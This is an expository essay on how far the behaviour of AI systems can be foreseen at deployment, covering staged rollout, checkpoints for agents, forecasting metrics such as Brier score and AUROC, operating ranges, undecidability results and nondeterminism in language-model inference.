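*AI Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* (Davidovic and Regan, 2023) recommends testing AI-enabled weapons throughout their life cycle and fielding them gradually, within clearly defined operating limits. A car firm could do the same by allowing only valley roads in summer at first, then mountain roads, and then fog. The firm would decide on each extension with a longer record of how the car drives, and a surprise at one stage can improve the forecast for the next. Surprises at the first stage can harm the people who share the road with the car, which is a reason to start where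 mistakes do the least harm.

An update is best treated as another deployment. *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, warns that each fix or new feature can change how a system behaves.

Some systems keep learning in use, so they change without an update. IEET's essay points out that retesting cannot keep up with them, because a system that passes a test one day has changed by the next. In another of Matthias's examples, a robot dog learns to save its battery by galloping and runs into a child. The maker may not have foreseen the galloping, but it could have foreseen that a robot free to change its gait might move faster, and it could have capped the speed. It is often easier to forecast the limits of what a learning system can do than which behaviour it will learn.

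Foresight is also difficult with an agent, a program that carries out a long task by itself in many steps. If someone starts an agent on Monday and plans to return on Thursday, by Wednesday it is dealing with the consequences of what it did on Tuesday, which its operator could not have listed at the start. Small uncertainties also accumulate. If each step independently has a 1 per cent chance of a serious surprise, the chance of completing 100 steps without one is about 37 per cent (0.99 to the power of 100).

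The operator could instead inspect the work every ten steps. Surprises would be just as common, but each forecast would have to cover only the next ten steps, which have about a 90 per cent chance of passing without one. The operator could also consider what has happened so far and stop the agent if it has gone wrong. Each inspection is in effect a new decision to deploy, provided that somebody checks the work and can stop the agent. If nobody will check until Thursday, Monday's forecast has to cover the whole run.

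### Forecasts before a run and checks after it

An operator may also get to decide after the system has produced its output but before the output has any effect. Zhou and colleagues write the forecast made before a run as p̂(V | i, s, u), the estimated probability of a result V, such as a right answer, given the task i, the system s and the user u. Once the output o exists, a checker can estimate p̂(V | i, o, s, u) instead. The extra information cannot make an ideal forecaster worse, because the forecaster could ignore it.

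A check on an AI system's output counts as foresight at deployment only if it happens before the system's actions take effect. When a program drafts a bank transfer and waits for a clerk to approve it, no money moves until the clerk decides, and the clerk can use everything in the draft to make that decision. When a car brakes automatically, nobody has a chance to approve the braking first. An agent that sends emails while it works has already affected other people by the time its final report is ready for checking.

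Checking every output can also defeat the purpose of a system. Matthias discusses a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, meant for places with no experienced pathologist. An expert could verify each diagnosis, but a clinic with such an expert would not need the program. Other systems work too fast for a person to follow, or use information that the person lacks. Matthias mentions the controller of sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building, where the speed and the number of variables make human control in real time impossible.

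The designers of the cancer program made missed cancers very unlikely but took less care to avoid false alarms. A clinic that knows this before it starts using the program can plan to send patients with a positive result to a hospital for a second test, without having to judge which diagnoses are wrong.

### Objections to the test

When the possible harms are mild, an operator who can watch a system and undo its mistakes often has no need to foresee them. If the lift develops a bad routine, the manager can reset it, and a few people will have waited too long. But resetting a system would not undo the injury to the child in Matthias's example. An operator who relies on monitoring is also predicting that someone will notice the problem in time and be able to repair the damage.

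Matthias's Mars vehicle shows how the second of these can fail. In his example, radio signals take twenty minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. A technician who sees the vehicle approaching a hole is looking at a twenty-minute-old picture, and a command to stop takes another twenty minutes to arrive. Watching helps only if the vehicle is more than forty minutes from the hole when the camera first captures the hole. Monitoring can make forecasting easier because the operator no longer has to predict each mistake, but the operator still has to predict how fast mistakes will do harm and whether anyone can reverse them.

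It seems reasonable to expect developers to foresee what a system will do even if they cannot know at release what users will ask, because they can forecast by type of request. With a language model that accepts any text, they can measure before release how often it gets questions about drug doses wrong, and they can be confident that someone will ask such questions. The user, who knows the actual question, can then make a more specific forecast.

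The developer can also have the system refuse some requests. Zhou and colleagues suggest that passengers would accept a car that refuses a route when the estimated risk is high or the estimate is very uncertain. A refusal rule lets the developer release a system without knowing every input it will receive. But the rule has to recognise dangerous inputs, and some people will try to evade it. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to see can make a classifier confidently mislabel it, and there are far too many possible changes to test. The developer can foresee that someone will look for such changes, but not which ones they will find.

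The third objection is that developers, operators and the people affected can foresee different things, so "foreseeable at deployment" has no single meaning. That is true, but the argument from timing gives some guidance, because it concerns what the person making the decision could have foreseen. This includes what others could have told them, so a manufacturer whose test records show the car failing in fog should give those records to the family.

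Information can also get lost within an organisation. Taddeo and Blanchard point out that soldiers who know a weapon and the area well may understand the weapon's risks better than the senior officer who decides to use it, and that reports tend to lose detail as they move up the chain of command. The officer may then decide with less information than the army as a whole has. Courts have to settle whose foresight counts, and their tests differ between areas of law.

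A pedestrian on the pass made no decision about the car. Even if the manufacturer and the family both had excellent forecasts, she might not know whether an approaching car will stop for her. Their forecasts can protect her only if they act on them, such as by keeping the car off the pass in fog. Her own foresight matters because she must also decide whether to step into the road.

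## How predictability is defined and measured mathematically

Zhou and colleagues distinguish the system's own task, the *base problem*, from the task of forecasting whether the system will succeed, the *alt problem* (short for "alternative"). For the car, the base problem is to reach the hotel, and the alt problem is to predict whether it will. The formal account measures how hard the alt problem is.

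### Expected success and unpredictability

The definitions use these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning | For the car |
|---|---|---|
| i | The instance, meaning one case of the task | One journey |
| s | The system | The car |
| u | The user | The passengers |
| E | The mix of cases, meaning how often each combination of i, s and u comes up | All the trips people take in such cars |
| V | The result to forecast, called "validity" | 1 for a safe arrival, 0 for anything else |
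| v | The value V turns out to have | What happened on this trip |
| p | The true probability of each result, given i, s and u | The real chance of a safe arrival |
| p̂ | A forecaster's estimate of p | "80 per cent" |
| F_b | A family of forecasters, limited by a budget b | Formulas that use at most b facts about the trip |
| S | The loss, a penalty for the gap between forecast and result | The squared error |

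The *expected validity* of a system is its average result:

𝕍(p, E) = average of V over the cases in E

If V can only be 1 or 0, this is the success rate. Zhou and colleagues say that AI developers have traditionally tried to maximize it.

*Unpredictability* is the lowest average loss that any forecaster in the family can reach:

ℚ(p, E, F_b) = minimum, over every p̂ in F_b, of the average of S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)

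A lower ℚ means a more predictable system. The mix of cases can be as narrow as one person's questions to a chatbot or as wide as the questions from all its users. An extended definition also lets the forecaster use earlier cases, such as the car's last five trips.

The loss S has to be *strictly proper*, which means that a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. Plain distance between forecast and result fails this test. If a car arrives safely 70 per cent of the time, a forecaster who says "70 per cent" is off by 0.3 when the car arrives and by 0.7 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A forecaster who exaggerates and says "100 per cent" is off by only 0.30 on average. With squared distance, the true forecast has an average loss of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, which is lower than the exaggerated forecast's 0.30.

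Zhou and colleagues apply the same sum to a biased coin to show that ℚ may never reach zero. Someone who knows the coin's exact bias still has a loss of 0.21 per toss, because the remaining uncertainty can't be reduced.

The six imaginary cars all have an expected validity of 62.5 per cent, but their values of ℚ differ. Without any facts about the trip, the best forecast for each car is 62.5 per cent, which gives a loss of 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.23. Let F_1 be the family of logistic formulas that use one fact. (A logistic formula turns a weighted sum of facts into a probability.) In an extreme version of the example, the car that has trouble with bends always succeeds on the straightest 62.5 per cent of roads and fails on the others. A formula that uses only the number of bends then brings the loss close to zero. A formula that uses only the weather report does the same for the car that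 has trouble with fog. The two cars that depend on both facts need F_2, the family of formulas that use two facts.

For the last two cars, no small formula of this kind helps much. One might follow a complicated but fixed pattern and the other might fail at random, yet they would have about the same ℚ for F_2. If all computable forecasters were allowed, with enough data and time, ℚ would approach zero for the car with the fixed pattern but stay at 0.23 for the random one. A value of ℚ therefore means little unless the family of forecasters is stated.

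Nobody can calculate ℚ exactly for a real system, since that would require trying every forecaster in the family on unlimited cases. Testing one assessor gives only an upper limit on ℚ. If its average loss is 0.15, then ℚ is at most about 0.15 for any family that contains that assessor, allowing for chance variation in the test.

### The Brier score, calibration error and AUROC

Research on AI systems commonly uses three measures of forecasts, and ten trips can illustrate each one. A forecaster gives the car a 90 per cent chance of arriving safely on each of five clear days and a 20 per cent chance on each of five foggy days.

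| Weather | Forecast | Safe arrivals | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 4 | 1 |
| Fog | 20% | 2 | 3 |

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between forecast and result, with success as 1 and failure as 0. It is a loss, so lower is better, and it is strictly proper. The squared differences here add up to 4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.8² + 3 × 0.2² = 2.25, so the Brier score for the ten forecasts is 0.225. A forecaster who said "50 per cent" every time would get 0.25.

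*Calibration error* measures how far stated probabilities are from observed frequencies. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the common version, which sorts forecasts into bins and finds the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. On clear days, the forecast was 90 per cent and the car succeeded 80 per cent of the time, a gap of 0.1. In fog, the forecast was 20 per cent and the car succeeded 40 per cent of the time, a gap of 0.2. Each bin holds half the trips, so the calibration error is 0.15.

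The choice of bins can affect the result. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a study of people's judgements about blood cells, participants often rounded their forecasts to multiples of 5 or 10 per cent, so many forecasts fell exactly on the border between two bins. The researchers calculated their measures twice, once with these forecasts in the lower bin and once with them in the upper bin, and averaged the results.

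*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. The ten trips include six successes and four failures, which make 24 success-failure pairs. The success had the higher forecast in 12 pairs, the two forecasts were equal in 10, and the failure had the higher forecast in 2. The AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a forecaster who gives every trip the same probability gets 0.5.

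Ties matter when forecasts are round numbers. The formula Rabanser and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of measures for AI agents, repeats it. Applied literally, the formula gives 12 / 24 = 0.5 for the ten trips and zero for a forecaster who always states the same number.

A forecaster can do well on calibration error and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. One who said "60 per cent" before all ten trips would have no calibration error, since six of the ten succeeded, but the forecasts would not show which trips to avoid. One who halved every forecast, to 45 and 10 per cent, would rank the trips as before and keep the AUROC of 0.71, but the calibration error would rise from 0.15 to 0.325. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models had become better calibrated, but on one of two benchmarks they were no better at separating their successes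 from their failures.

The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. Murphy showed in 1973 how to split it into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution

*Uncertainty* depends only on the base rate r and equals r(1 − r), here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. *Reliability* here means a calibration error with squared gaps, so lower is better. It is half of 0.1² plus half of 0.2², or 0.025. *Resolution* measures how far the success rates in the bins lie from the base rate. The bins' rates of 80 and 40 per cent are each 20 percentage points from the base rate of 60 per cent, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. The loss is therefore 0.24 + 0.025 − 0.04 = 0.225, as before. If the forecaster had said 80 and 40 per cent, the loss would have been 0.20. To lower it further, the forecaster would need new information that separates good trips from bad ones within the same weather.

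Atmospheric science has prioritized calibration, while machine learning has prioritized discrimination, according to *Bayesian Complete-Pooling in Cross-Subject Classification for Motor Imagery Electroencephalogram* (2026), a paper on classifying brain signals.

These formulas do not account for when the forecaster made the forecast. Rabanser and colleagues ask an agent to rate its confidence after it has finished a task, so their scores measure how well the agent judges completed work.

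### The complaint router

Zhou and colleagues compare four programs that route consumer complaints to five departments, which should receive 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5 per cent of the complaints. One program chooses departments at random, one always chooses department 4, one is always right and one is always wrong.

A clerk who knows these shares and how the router works, but has not read the complaint, could try to forecast the output (which department the router will choose) or the outcome (whether that choice will be right).

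If the router always chooses department 4, the clerk can predict its output every time. Only 15 per cent of complaints belong there, so when guessing whether the router is right, the clerk does best by always saying "wrong", which is correct 85 per cent of the time. If the router chooses at random, the clerk can predict its output only 20 per cent of the time. It is right one time in five whatever the complaint, so a guess of "wrong" is correct 80 per cent of the time. If the router is perfect, the clerk's best guess at its output is department 1, which is correct 35 per cent of the time, but the clerk knows for certain that the router will be right.

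| Router | Success rate | Clerk names the output | Clerk correctly says "right" or "wrong" | Predictability printed by Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always department 4 | 15% | 100% | 85% | 0.70 |
| Random | 20% | 20% | 80% | 0.20 |
| Always right | 100% | 35% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Always wrong | 0% | Depends on how it picks a wrong department | 100% | 1.00 |

A router's correctness is easiest to predict when it is always right or always wrong, even though the clerk can seldom predict what output the always-right router will give.

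The figures of 0.70 and 0.20 do not seem to follow from the paper's definition. The paper defines predictability, ℙ, as the probability that the best forecaster in a family correctly predicts whether the system will succeed on a given case. In this example, the family contains every forecaster that a computer could run, including a program that always predicts failure. That program is correct 85 per cent of the time for the department 4 router and 80 per cent for the random one. The best forecaster must do at least as well, so ℙ should be at least 0.85 for the department 4 router and 0.80 for the random one.

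Zhou and colleagues get 0.70, their ceiling for all forecasters, by subtracting an assumed irreducible uncertainty of 0.30 from 1. That uncertainty might limit how often anyone can name the right department for a complaint, but the forecaster only has to say whether the answer is department 4, which is easier. The paper's figures of 1.00 for the other two routers also exceed the supposed ceiling.

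Other readings of ℙ do not explain the table's figures either. If ℙ meant the chance of naming the router's output, 0.20 would be correct for the random router, but the department 4 router should have 1.00. If it meant the chance of naming the right department, 0.70 would make sense for the department 4 router, but the random router should have the same figure, because the complaints are the same. The figures are probably mistakes, though they appear in the journal's published text and the University of Primorska's repository record for the article by Zhou and colleagues lists no correction.

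The paper's main point still holds, because a system's success and its predictability can still differ. A weaker form of its claim that randomness in a system makes forecasting harder also holds. An expert who knows where each complaint belongs can always say whether department 4 was the right choice, but can say whether the random router chose correctly only 80 per cent of the time.

### How the base rate distorts scores

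Always predicting that the random router will be wrong is correct 80 per cent of the time only because the router is usually wrong. The Brier score has a similar problem, because it also depends on how often the system succeeds. If a system succeeds at a rate r and nobody can tell which attempts will succeed, the best forecast is a probability of r every time, and its average loss is r(1 − r)² + (1 − r)r² = r(1 − r). This loss is highest, at 0.25, when the system succeeds half the time, and falls towards zero as the success rate approaches 0 or 1.

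The best possible loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the random router and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for a system that is right 70 per cent of the time with no sign of when it will be right. By this measure the random router is more predictable, even though a forecaster knows only each system's success rate.

The distortion is more dangerous when a system is usually right. Consider a system that succeeds in 95 of 100 cases and always reports complete certainty. It is penalised 0 for each success and 1 for each failure, so its Brier score is 0.05, but it flags none of the failures. A better forecaster might give ten of the cases, including all five failures, a 50 per cent chance of success and the other 90 a 100 per cent chance, for a Brier score of 10 × 0.25 / 100 = 0.025. The scores differ by only 0.025, but an operator who used the second set of forecasts and double-checked the ten doubtful cases would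 catch every failure.

Rabanser and colleagues use 1 minus the Brier score as an agent's overall predictability score. They describe their measures as independent of raw accuracy, but this one depends on it, because a system that is always certain it will succeed and does so 95% of the time would score 0.95. They also report calibration and AUROC separately, and this system's AUROC of 0.5 would show that its confidence does not distinguish its successes from its failures.

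### Skill relative to the base rate

One remedy is to ask how much better a forecaster does than somebody who knows only the base rate:

skill = 1 − (Brier score) / (r(1 − r))

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one who always states the base rate has a skill of 0, and one who does worse than that has a negative skill. With a success rate of 95 per cent, the comparison loss is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The system that is always certain has a skill of about −0.05, and the forecaster who flagged ten cases has a skill of about 0.47. The best possible forecasts for the random router and for the system that is right 70 per cent of the time both have a skill of 0.

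*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for language models and their assessors, uses a related score devised by Winkler, which also gives 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for always stating the average. The paper warns that plain Brier scores are inconvenient for comparing models with different success rates. In its introductory example, one system answers 66 per cent of questions correctly and its assessor has a Brier score of 0.132, while another answers 50 per cent correctly and its assessor scores 0.029. By the simple formula above, the skills are about 0.41 and 0.88, so the less accurate system is much more predictable.

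Skill is undefined for a system that always succeeds or always fails, because the formula divides by r(1 − r), which is zero in both cases. AUROC is also undefined, because no pair contains both a success and a failure. The perfect and always-wrong routers therefore have no skill score, although their outcomes are completely predictable.

Skill is also unstable when a test contains very few failures. Suppose one of 100 cases fails and a forecaster gives the other 99 a 100 per cent chance of success. The skill is about 0.75 if the forecaster gave the failed case a 50 per cent chance of success, but about −0.01 if the forecaster gave it 100 per cent as well. Anyone testing a very reliable system therefore needs enough cases to include a fair number of failures.

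A skill of zero can mean either that the forecaster missed an obvious pattern or that there was no pattern to find. To tell these apart, researchers have to try better forecasters and better information, which is why Zhou and colleagues define ℚ as a minimum over a family.

### The operating range

Zhou and colleagues call the conditions under which it is acceptable to use a system its *validity envelope*, or *operating range* in plainer words. It is the largest part R of the mix of cases that meets two conditions:

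𝕍(p̂, R) ≥ ω, and the average of S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v) over R ≤ σ

Here ω (omega) is the lowest acceptable success rate and σ (sigma) is the highest acceptable loss for the forecasts. The first condition uses the success rate the forecaster expects, so the second is needed to rule out forecasters who are merely optimistic. A forecaster who gives every foggy trip a 99 per cent chance of success, when the true figure is 60, would easily satisfy the first condition. But the Brier loss would be 0.6 × 0.01² + 0.4 × 0.99², or about 0.39, which is worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 per cent.

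Both conditions apply to averages, so the acceptable set can include dangerous cases. Suppose 900 of 1,000 trips are in clear weather, with a 95 per cent chance of success, and 100 are in fog, with a 60 per cent chance. Forecasters know both figures. An operator requires a success rate of at least 94 per cent and an average loss of at most 0.05. The clear trips alone meet both requirements, with a loss of 0.0475. But the definition requires the largest acceptable set, which also includes 11 foggy trips whose passengers each have a 40 per cent chance of not arriving safely. With those trips added, the average loss is still just under 0.05 and the success rate is about 94.6 per cent.

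An operator can avoid this by accepting a case only if its forecast chance of success is at least some threshold τ (tau), a rule that Zhou and colleagues also describe. With τ at 90 per cent, the car would refuse every foggy trip. The rule works only if the forecasts are well calibrated, and a higher threshold means refusing more trips that would have gone well. Even a very low threshold can help. With four GPT-3 language models, refusing items with a forecast below 1 per cent avoided 46 per cent of the failures and lost 1.5 per cent of the correct answers.

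Pacchiardi and colleagues show the whole range of choices with an *accuracy-rejection curve*, which plots the system's accuracy on the remaining cases as more cases are rejected, starting with those that have the lowest forecasts. An operator picks a tolerable error rate and reads off what share of cases the system can still handle. In one of their illustrations, an operator who tolerates 20 per cent errors must reject 80 per cent of the cases with one system but only 60 per cent with another, so the second system's operating range is twice as large, at 40 per cent of the cases instead of 20.

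### The trade-off between success and predictability

If predictability were the only goal, a system that always fails would be ideal. Pacchiardi and colleagues avoid this by scoring each language model together with its assessor, so that a pair does well only if the model succeeds often and the assessor accurately predicts when it will. Zhou and colleagues suggest plotting success against predictability and considering the systems that no other system beats on both. In a competition for agents that navigate a simulated world, an entry called Sparklemotion was more accurate than one called Juohmaru but much less predictable. Neither wins on both measures, so the choice between them depends on how serious a failure would be.

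Pacchiardi and colleagues compare a car that always detects pedestrians by day but often fails at night with one that performs better overall but fails at random. Suppose each car makes 100 trips, half of them at night. The first car completes all 50 day trips and 30 of the night trips, or 80 in total. The second completes 90, and nobody can tell which 10 will fail. Each successful trip scores 1 and each failure scores −c.

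An owner gains 50 by using the car with night trouble only by day, and 90 − 10c by using the other car for everything. The more predictable car is better if c is more than 4, meaning a failure does more harm than four successful trips do good. The harm from hitting a pedestrian far exceeds that threshold, but the harm from a failed autocomplete suggestion doesn't, since the writer can ignore it.

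Zhou and colleagues argue that developers should prioritize predictability over performance. The calculation supports this where failures are serious and the operator can decline cases that seem likely to fail, but less so where failures are minor or someone has to handle those cases anyway.

Zhou and colleagues point out that keeping a system simple makes its output easier to predict, but not necessarily its outcome. The router that always chooses department 4 is as simple as a router can be, but to predict which of its choices will be right, a forecaster has to work out which complaints belong to department 4, which is part of the problem the router was supposed to solve. The clerk who has not read the complaints can do no better than give each choice a 15 per cent chance of being right, and those forecasts have zero skill.

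A more complex router that had learned to recognise complaints for every department would spare the forecaster that work. If it had learned only part of the task, the forecaster would have to do the rest, and would need to know which kinds of complaint the router still gets wrong.

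## What theory says cannot be foreseen

Several results in mathematics and computer science suggest that a system can be unpredictable in principle even when its workings determine its output. A forecaster could still predict some such systems, such as a complaint router that makes no random draws, by running an identical copy on the same input. Each result rests on assumptions about the forecaster or the system that do not always hold for AI systems in use.

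### The halting problem

The *halting problem* is to tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run for ever. A program that counts down from ten finishes, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number, with no instruction to stop, runs for ever. A proof that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936 shows that no program can solve this problem in every case.

Suppose a program, called the checker, could take the text of any program together with an input and always finish with a correct answer about whether that program halts on that input. A programmer could then write another program, called Contrary, which takes the text of a program and runs the checker to find out whether that program would halt if its input were its own text. If the checker's output is "halts", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the output is "runs for ever", Contrary stops. When Contrary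 is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts. This contradicts the assumption that the checker is always correct, so the checker cannot exist.

Running a program can show that it halts, but no amount of waiting can show that it will run for ever. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this to a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. One program in the paper searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, still an open problem, is that no such number exists. The program is short and involves no chance, and tests of up to a million steps found nothing wrong with it. But to certify that it will never open the safe, the gatekeeper would have to prove the conjecture.

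### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that if a question about what a program does has different answers for different programs, no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program. His theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as how many lines it has.

The proof turns a question about halting into a question about behaviour. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever deletes a file. To find out whether some program M halts on an input i, a programmer could write a new program that runs M on i, with M's own access to files blocked, and deletes a file if M finishes. The new program deletes a file exactly when M halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Similar constructions work for other kinds of behaviour.

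Both proofs assume a checker that covers every program, always answers and is never wrong. They also assume that programs can use unlimited time and memory. A tool that sometimes answers "don't know" is possible, and so is a correct forecast about a particular program, like the one that counts down from ten.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) that no method can check whether an arbitrary AI system always behaves as intended, but they stress that this limit applies to arbitrary systems. Engineers can still build a system from parts whose behaviour they have proved. They can also add a filter that replaces any output it rejects with an approved one. The filter works only if somebody can write down what to reject, which Melo and colleagues regard as the main practical difficulty.

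*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that no method can decide whether a "Turing-complete AGI" has any non-trivial alignment property, which roughly means a property of doing what people want. A Turing-complete system can run any program, given enough memory. If a system will run any program its users type in, predicting its response to every input is as hard as predicting what every program will do. But this argument still assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has.

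### A network of fixed size

The network that processes a car's camera images has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed number of calculations on each image and always finishes. The halting problem therefore doesn't arise. The image also has a fixed size. Melo and colleagues point out that if the input has L bits, somebody could in principle run the network on all 2<sup>L</sup> possible inputs and check every output.

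Trying every possible input would take too much computation. A prompt of 40 characters, at 8 bits each, has 320 bits, which allows about 2 × 10<sup>96</sup> different prompts, while the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. A cleverer method might avoid trying every input, for instance by dividing the inputs into regions where the network behaves in a simple way, but there can be a great many regions too.

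*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether a method could determine, for any transformer encoder, if some input leads to a given output. A transformer is the kind of network behind today's language models, and a transformer encoder reads a text and can classify it. For a spam filter, the question might be whether any message contains all the known signs of spam and still gets through.

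No method can always answer for idealised encoders that accept texts of any length. A method does exist if the length is limited, or if the encoder stores each number in a fixed number of bits, as real computers do. With fixed-size numbers, however, its worst-case running time grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. These results cover whole classes of encoder, so a particular spam filter could still be easy to check.

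Guarantees are harder to give for an agent than for a single network. Melo and colleagues note that operators cut off a language model's answer after a fixed number of steps, in case the model never produces the marker that ends it. A program that calls the model repeatedly, with no limit on the number of calls, may still never finish. Capping the calls ensures that it finishes and makes its behavior up to the cap decidable, though working out that behavior could take an enormous amount of computation.

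### Computational irreducibility

A process is *computationally irreducible*, a term from Stephen Wolfram, if the only way to find out where it ends up is to work through every step. A car driving round a four-kilometre circuit at a steady 60 kilometres an hour is reducible, because anyone can calculate where it will be at any later time without following it round. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) summarises the idea as the claim that nobody can predict the complex behaviour of programs without running them.

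The claim is too strong if it covers all programs, since the car on the circuit could be a program. But there is a proof for some programs. Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper who only wants to know whether a program will do something forbidden within its first T steps. The gatekeeper can always find out by running the program for T steps, but any method that is never wrong must take nearly that long on at least one program. The proof uses a variant of Contrary that runs the method on its own text and then does the opposite of what the method predicted. If the method finished early, the program would have time to make the prediction wrong before step T.

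Irreducibility is usually a conjecture for a particular AI system, because proving it means ruling out every possible shortcut. It also applies only to exact forecasts. A passenger who has noticed that a self-driving car slows down in fog can roughly forecast its speed without doing any of its neural network's calculations.

Where there is no shortcut, a forecaster can still run a copy of the system. This counts as foresight if the copy finishes before the decision to deploy and its actions affect nobody. For example, a bank can run an agent on last month's invoices, with payments disabled, before letting it handle money. A forecast that needs a full run is still possible, but it takes a lot of computation and is useless if the decision cannot wait.

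A more serious limitation of running a copy is that the copy needs the same input as the original. The passengers deciding at eight o'clock whether to cross the pass cannot give a copy of the car the images that its cameras will record at ten. Other drivers will also react to the real car, and their reactions will affect its next input. The forecaster therefore has to simulate the fog and the other drivers, preferably many times with different assumptions. If the car arrives safely in 900 of 1,000 simulated trips, and the simulation is realistic, the forecaster can put the chance of a safe arrival at about 90 per cent, but will still have little idea of exactly when the car will brake.

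Running a program also cannot prove that it will never do a particular thing. Yampolskiy quotes the researchers Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who write that there are fundamental limits to verifying that code will "always satisfy desirable properties, unless we execute the code". But even a successful run doesn't guarantee that the code will behave well on other inputs or at later steps, although a failed run does prove that it can go wrong.

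### Sensitivity to small differences

A forecaster with a perfect copy of a system may still predict it wrongly if the starting conditions are slightly off and the system magnifies the difference. Suppose an error in another vehicle's position doubles every second in a traffic simulation. An error of one millimetre grows to about a metre in ten seconds, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. Measuring the position ten times more precisely delays this by only about 3.3 seconds. Mathematicians call such systems chaotic, and their rules can be very simple. *Predictability of AI Decisions* argues that the same kind of unpredictability can emerge in agents that learn by trial and error, especially on complex tasks with many inputs.

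Language models can give different answers to the same prompt even when the operator removes the random draws by having the program always choose the most likely word or word fragment. This happens even though a forecaster can in principle copy every number in a computer exactly, so sensitivity to small differences should not matter.

The reason is rounding. A computer that keeps only three significant digits gets different answers depending on the order in which it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 is 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the last digits of the result.

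Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, rejects a common explanation that a language model's output varies for the same input mainly because a graphics chip does many calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. Ordinary use of a language model seldom involves sums of that kind, and multiplying the same large tables of numbers 1,000 times on such a chip gave exactly the same result each time.

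The number of other people using the server varies. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The calculations for the same request are therefore rounded slightly differently when the server is busy than when it is quiet. The difference is usually too small to affect which word is most likely. But when two words are almost tied, it can change which one the model chooses, and the model then continues from different text.

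Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by giving Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with random sampling turned off. Each answer was 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments) long. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed when giving Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

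The lab then replaced the routines that do the sums with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new versions were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two consistent versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's developers added the method to their program for running language models.

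So the variation is irreducible for a user, who cannot see the server's load, but the operator can record the load or remove its effect. Removing the variation also makes running a copy more useful, because one run then exactly predicts the next run of the same prompt on the same setup. A user who changes a word in the prompt has to run the model again.

Both versions of the sentence about Feynman are correct, because Queens is part of New York City. But different outputs do not always lead to the same outcome. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, or the number or version of the graphics chips, can change a model's answers enough to affect its accuracy. The problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. A rounding difference early in the working can change what follows.

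### Systems that act against the forecast

Contrary defeats the checker by obtaining its prediction and doing something else. A much simpler system can do the same. Suppose a car can turn left or right, and a forecaster announces a probability p that it will turn left. The car turns right if p is 50 per cent or more and left if p is lower. Every announced forecast has a squared error of at least 0.25, which is no better than forecasting a fair coin toss at 50 per cent. The car's choice is not random, however, and a forecaster who keeps the forecast hidden from the car can be right every time.

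The trick works only if the forecast reaches the system before it acts and the system responds by doing the opposite. Many systems respond more mildly, and the forecaster can then allow for the response. For example, a jam on the pass might have an 80 per cent chance if nobody forecasts one, and each percentage point in the announced forecast might keep enough drivers away to lower that chance by half a point. Announcing 80 per cent would then make the true chance 40 per cent, but announcing about 53 per cent would be accurate, because 80 minus half of 53 is about 53.

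Another way around the problem is to make the forecast conditional. The forecast "The car will crash in fog today" may turn out false because the passengers heard it and took the train, but "If you take the car in fog, it has a 40 per cent chance of not arriving" remains sound whether or not they take the car.

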